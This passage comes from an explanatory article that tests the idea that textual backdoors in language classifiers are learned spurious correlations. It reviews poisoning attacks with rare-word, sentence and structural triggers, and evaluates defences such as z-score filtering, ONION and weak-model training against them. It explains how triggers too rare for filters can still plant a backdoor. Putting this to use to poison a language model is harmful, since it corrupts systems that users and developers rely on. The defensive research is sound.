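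An ablation can also miss a feature that matters. Suppose the task features add 3 to the score of a favourable review, and "mb" activates two features that each subtract 5. With both active, the score is −7. Switching off one raises it to −2, which gives the review only a 12% probability of being positive, so the label stays negative. Switching off both restores the score to 3 and the probability to 95%. A researcher who tested the features one at a time and looked only at the labels would wrongly conclude that neither was involved.

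## Removing the correlation as a test of the explanation

Switching off part of a trained network shows whether that part affects the output. Changing the training data tests an earlier step in the explanation. If a backdoor is a learned spurious correlation, a model trained without the correlation should not have the backdoor. Several defences against backdoors remove the correlation from the training data, so their results can serve as experiments.

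Successfully removing the correlation should lower the attack success rate to that of an unpoisoned model, which is above zero. Researchers also need to test removing the same number of clean texts instead, since a smaller training set might weaken a backdoor by itself.

### Filtering by z-score

The filter that He and colleagues built works in four steps:

1. Compute a z-score for every token and label, using the label's share of the whole training set as the expected share.
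2. Flag tokens whose scores lie about 18 standard deviations or more from the mean score of all tokens.
3. Drop every training text that contains a flagged token and carries the label linked to it.
4. Fine-tune a new model on the remaining texts.

The filter's main version first does the same with grammar. A parser turns each sentence into a tree, and the filter scores the paths from the top of the tree to each word's part of speech.

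On SST-2, with trigger strings in 20% of the training texts, filtering reduced the attack success rate from 100.0% to 9.0%. An unpoisoned model also gave the target label to 9.0% of triggered texts. On the other datasets, the rates after filtering and for an unpoisoned model were 32.8% and 32.6% on OLID, 0.7% and 0.6% on AG News, and 5.6% and 5.4% on QNLI. Clean accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.5% to 92.0%.

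Losing training data doesn't explain this. Another filter, which flags texts with unusual internal representations, removed the same number of SST-2 texts but left about two thirds of the poisoned ones, and the attack success rate stayed at 100.0%.

Dropping the poisoned texts removes the imbalance between labels, but it also removes the token and the wrong labels, so it can't show which of these caused the backdoor. A stricter experiment would keep the 100 poisoned film reviews and add "mb" to 100 favourable reviews with correct labels. The token would then be as common as before in reviews labelled negative, but it would no longer predict the label. McCoy and colleagues did something similar for a natural shortcut when they added training examples that contradicted the word-overlap rule.

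### When some of the poison remains

The filter failed against one attack on AG News that used a sentence structure as its trigger. It removed about 92% of the poisoned texts, but the attack success rate stayed at 99.5%. This appears to be a problem for the explanation, because removing most of the examples that created the correlation did not weaken the backdoor.

However, the poisoned 20% of AG News was 21,600 texts, so about 1,550 poisoned texts were left. These were 2% to 3% of the remaining training set, and the same kind of trigger had already worked well on SST-2 and QNLI at a poison rate of 1%. A more thorough filter, which compares a model's internal representations of each text with those of known clean texts, missed only 1.1% of the poison in the same data, or about 240 texts. The attack's success rate fell to 5.8%, close to the unpoisoned model's 4.1%.

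He and colleagues also used token scores alone to filter out the structural trigger at several poison rates. Multiplying the share of poison that the filter missed by the number of poisoned texts gives the approximate number left in each training set:

| Original poison rate | Poisoned SST-2 texts left | Attack success on SST-2 | Poisoned QNLI texts left | Attack success on QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
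| 0 (unpoisoned model) | 0 | 16.9% | 0 | 3.9% |
| 1% | 115 | 38.2% | 4 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 24 | 20.8% | 35 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 34 | 23.9% | 50 | 7.2% |
| 20% | 162 | 37.3% | 100 | 19.6% |

The success rate follows the number of poisoned texts left after filtering much more closely than the original poison rate. On SST-2 it was about the same at poison rates of 1% and 20%, because the filter left more than 100 poisoned texts both times. The backdoor weakens as fewer poisoned texts remain, which is better evidence for the explanation than a single success or failure. The counts of 24 and 34 are less certain than the rest because the published error rates at 5% and 10% are identical for the two datasets, which may be a copying mistake.

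The attack's success rate depends on the model as well as on how many poisoned texts are left. After the same full filter on QNLI, it was 19.1% for BERT-base, 15.5% for BERT-large and 60.3% for RoBERTa-base. The filter doesn't use the model, so all three had the same training texts. They evidently differed in how much they learned from the few poisoned texts that remained.

### Triggers too rare for the filter

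A token that always appears with the same label has a z-score of only the square root of its count, so a few poisoned texts can create a backdoor without giving the token an extreme score.

If the scores of ordinary tokens varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1, a token that occurred with only one label in a balanced dataset would need to appear in 18², or 324, texts to reach the filter's cut-off of 18 standard deviations. The number would be higher in practice, because many real words are connected with the label and so scores vary much more. Dai and Chen planted a working backdoor with "mb" in 100 film reviews, far too few for the filter to flag it.

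Collecting more clean data makes the trigger stand out less. If the film-review set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 reviews with the same 100 poisoned ones, "mb" would still score about 10, while the score of "excellent" would rise from 19 to 60. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the larger dataset might not protect the model either.

In the published tests at low poison rates, He and colleagues used only the structural trigger, so the results don't show how well the filter catches rare-word triggers at those rates. With 1,000 poisoned QNLI texts, the smallest number they tried on that dataset, the filter missed 0.4% of them. Filters based on internal representations did much worse at low rates. At a poison rate of 5%, one missed all the poisoned QNLI texts and another missed 74.8%.

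### Checking the model's response before removing texts

A filter can look for tokens that change the model's predictions rather than for tokens with extreme label counts. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a backdoor as the model memorising one element that many training texts share, such as a word or sentence structure.

Their method lists the words that occur in more than 0.5% of training texts, which gives 368 candidates out of 15,104 on SST-2. It inserts each candidate into texts that lack it and runs the suspect model on them. If a word moves at least 85% of predictions to one label, the method drops every training text that contains the word and trains a new model on the rest. It treats repeated sentences, grammatical structures and writing styles in the same way.

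Wang and colleagues' method reduced the average attack success rate from 93.41% to 11.20% across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, while clean accuracy fell from 92.74% to 91.89%. On AG News with a structural trigger, the kind the z-score filter failed to stop, the method reduced attack success from 98.1% to 5.2%. Removing exactly the poisoned texts before training gave 5.1%.

This tests the explanation more completely than filtering by label counts does. The insertions show that the suspect model relies on the element, and retraining shows that the reliance disappears when the examples are removed.

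However, the method never tests a trigger found in fewer than 0.5% of texts. Wang and colleagues justify this threshold by saying that attacks with a poison rate below 1% have low success rates. But in their own results on SST-2, a rare-word attack succeeded 89.5% of the time at a poison rate of 0.85%. The trigger in the 100 poisoned reviews would meet the threshold in a set of 10,000 reviews but not in a set of 100,000.

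They also prove that an upper bound on the error for triggered texts falls as the trigger becomes more frequent in training. This fits their account but doesn't prove that a trigger must be frequent, because the actual error can be far below the bound.

### Deleting unlikely words

ONION leaves the correlation in the model and tries to remove the trigger from each text before classification. According to *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023), ONION deletes one word at a time and uses GPT-2, an unpoisoned language model, to measure how the text's perplexity changes. If deleting a word makes the text much more predictable, ONION treats the word as an outlier and removes it. A set of clean texts determines how large the change must be.

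A string like "mb" makes almost any sentence less predictable, so ONION should usually find it. A fluent sentence about watching a 3D film contains no such word. In tests on SST-2 by Liu, Wang and colleagues (*From Shortcuts to Triggers*, 2023), ONION reduced the success rate of rare-word triggers from 97.8% to 18.8%, but reduced the success rate of an inserted sentence only from 99.8% to 92.8%.

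ONION also deletes legitimate words. Clean accuracy in the rare-word tests fell from 90.9% to 87.8% on SST-2, and from 83.2% to 74.0% on a collection of social-media posts, where unusual words and spellings are probably common.

He et al. found that ONION didn't help on SST-2, where the rare-word attack still succeeded 100.0% of the time. They seem to have used it to clean the training set, which would explain the difference. A method that removes the trigger from 80% of texts would cut the success rate to about 20% if it were applied to the test texts. If it were applied to the 13,470 poisoned training sentences instead, about 2,700 would keep the trigger, which is more than enough to plant the backdoor.

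A newer method chooses words by their effect on the model instead of their effect on perplexity. In *Unmasking Backdoors*, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) give each token a suspicion score that combines the attention it receives with how sensitive the predicted label's score is to the token's vector. If the suspicion score is unusually high for clean text, the method changes one or two of the token's characters and classifies the text again. They report large reductions in attack success. However, they designed the method for short, rare triggers, and a trigger spread over many ordinary words might not make any one token stand out.

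### Letting a second model learn the trigger

Liu and colleagues keep the poisoned texts but give the main model little reason to learn from them. They train it together with a weaker model, made from the first few layers of the same network, which should learn the trigger more easily than the task. For each text, they combine the two models' predicted probabilities:

combined probabilities = softmax(log p + β log b)

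The label probabilities from the main model and the weaker model are p and b, and β sets the weaker model's influence. The softmax function rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Training reduces the loss of the combined prediction, and afterwards the main model makes predictions without the weaker one.

Take a favourable review that contains "mb" and carries the negative label. Suppose that the main model gives "negative" a probability of 5%, while the weaker model has learned the trigger and gives it 99%. With β = 1, the combined probability is

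(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

The main model's residual on this review falls from 0.95 to 0.16, so the review strengthens the trigger much less there. This method deliberately uses gradient starvation and resembles the honeypot that Tang and colleagues attached to a low layer.

Some pressure from the wrong labels remains. One of the remedies that Liu and colleagues tried, R-Drop, runs each text through the model twice with different units randomly switched off and penalises disagreement between the two predictions. These are their results on SST-2, with clean accuracy taken from the rare-word tests:

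| Defence | Attack success, rare words | Attack success, inserted sentence | Attack success, sentence structure | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| ONION | 18.8% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 87.8% |
| Weaker model | 10.0% | 18.2% | 29.1% | 90.6% |
| Weaker model and R-Drop | 6.1% | 12.6% | 23.0% | 91.2% |
| None (unpoisoned model) | 11.2% | 21.9% | 25.2% | 91.2% |

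The weaker model helps against all three triggers, which is consistent with all of them being shortcuts. This defense requires no list of suspicious words, but it depends on the trigger being easier to learn than the task.

If the weaker model also learns easy clean texts, the main model gets less training from those too. This may be why clean accuracy on AG News in the rare-word test fell from 94.5% to 89.8% with the weaker model alone. Adding R-Drop raised it to 94.9%.

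With R-Drop, the attack success rates on SST-2 are below those of the unpoisoned model. Removing a correlation should only restore the unpoisoned rate, so the defence must also have changed how the model treats triggered texts in some other way. The effect was stronger when Liu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to detect offensive posts: the success rate was 0.00% for both the inserted sentence and the structural trigger, and clean accuracy fell by about three points. A low rate is good for a defender, but as a test of the explanation it is harder to interpret than the z-score filter's almost exact return to the unpoisoned rate.

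Researchers are still developing the idea. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a method that adds a parallel branch to the network, lets the branch absorb the backdoor during training, and then removes that branch. The method requires no additional clean data.

### Tests on larger language models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *P2P*, tested several older defences on Qwen-3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, language models with about 8 billion parameters each. The poison rate was 2% for inserted words and sentences. These are the results for Qwen on SST-2:

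| Defence | Attack success, rare words | Clean accuracy | Attack success, inserted sentence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 94.6% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| ONION | 25.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 92.8% |
| Translation into another language and back | 41.2% | 83.0% | 28.3% | 83.9% |
| Backdoor keyword identification | 99.8% | 93.1% | 100.0% | 89.0% |
| Restricted training (Zhu and colleagues) | 31.8% | 95.4% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
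| P2P | 6.0% | 95.7% | 3.6% | 96.4% |

ONION has the same strength and weakness on Qwen as on BERT, as we would expect from its mechanism. Keyword identification, which drops training texts containing words with an unusually large effect on predictions, had no effect on Qwen, although it had reduced the success rate of rare words on SST-2 to 13.9% in the BERT experiments by Liu and colleagues. The poison rate was also lower in the Qwen experiments, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference.

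P2P had the lowest attack success rates, but it doesn't remove the correlation. It adds a harmless trigger to a subset of texts, equal to 20% to 30% of the training data, and gives those texts new labels, such as a second "positive" and a second "negative". Users then add the harmless trigger to every input and accept only the new labels as answers. The original poisoned texts stay in the training set, so the result shows that a second learned rule can override the first. It doesn't test whether removing the correlation would remove the backdoor.

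The comparison doesn't include the z-score filter, the method of Wang and colleagues or the weaker model. Liu and colleagues tested the weaker model with R-Drop on Llama-2-7B. On SST-2, the success rate of rare words fell from 93.8% to 7.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.8% to 94.6%. The direct evidence from larger models is consistent with the results on BERT, but there is much less of it.

### Weight decay and noise

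Regularisation can weaken a shortcut even if no one has identified the shortcut. In the hand calculation, weight decay (the penalty on large weights) reduced the weight of "mb" much more than that of "excellent". Adding random noise to the inputs can have a similar effect. In linear regression, noise with variance σ² adds σ²w² to the average squared error for each weight w, so it acts as a penalty on large weights.

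Yang and colleagues tried both remedies on their image networks, with between 1 and 100 marked training images. At suitable strengths, each reduced the pattern's effect on predictions and improved accuracy on marked test images, without much loss of accuracy on clean images. Neither fully prevented the network from learning the pattern. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, did not help unless it also reduced accuracy on clean images.

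They also tried to remove the influence of the marked images from trained networks. Neither of the two methods they used was effective, even though the examples to remove are known in advance in such methods. This is consistent with the filtering results, because filtering trains a new model without the poisoned texts. Together, the results suggest that a link is harder to remove from a trained model's weights than from the training data.

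Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any small group of examples can change the trained model. It does this by adding noise during training, which can greatly reduce accuracy. The limit also makes it harder for the model to learn from legitimate words that occur in only a few texts.

### Planted and natural features

All these methods assume something about the trigger, such as an extreme label count, an unlikely spelling or a pattern that a weak model can learn. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that some such assumption is unavoidable, because nothing in the data alone distinguishes a planted feature from a natural one.

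They pasted hats onto training photographs of cats without changing the labels, which made a classifier more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared. A dataset could contain cats in hats without any attacker. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on unaltered data answer "tennis ball". In text, a director's name that occurs in 100 reviews, all positive, has the same statistics as a planted trigger.

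Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples that contain it. The output here measures how strongly the model favours the example's given label. A feature is strong if one more training example with it makes the model noticeably more confident about the others. They compare only features that occur in equally many examples. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, they argue, an attacker could use that feature instead, so a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one first.

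To estimate strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small image networks for each experiment, generally on random halves of CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on an image based on which other images the network was trained on. They then searched for groups of images that most increased the model's confidence in one another's labels, removed the highest-scoring 10% of images, and trained again.

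With 1.5% of the images poisoned and mislabelled, the method raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 19.9% to 85.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. It also worked on a much weaker attack with correct labels, which had reduced accuracy on triggered images only to 75.6%. The method raised that to 83.7% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. So even a weak trigger can be the strongest feature of its size.

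A very frequent trigger was harder to detect. In one experiment with 5% of the images poisoned, the estimated strength barely distinguished poisoned images from clean ones. A random half of the dataset still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the networks to learn the trigger so well that one more poisoned image made no difference. The trigger was very effective, but its strength by the definition above was therefore close to zero. Training on random subsets containing 30% of the dataset fixed the problem, but the researchers could see that the original estimate was wrong because they knew which images they had poisoned.

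The method hasn't been tested on text triggers spread across many words, since all eight experiments used CIFAR-10, an image dataset. It has one advantage against such triggers, because it searches for groups of examples rather than for a single suspicious word. But an attack like BITE shifts the frequencies of many ordinary words that also occur in clean texts, so the poisoned group would have no sharp boundary. Natural groups, such as reviews of one popular film, might increase the model's confidence in one another's labels just as much, and removing them would deprive the classifier of useful examples.
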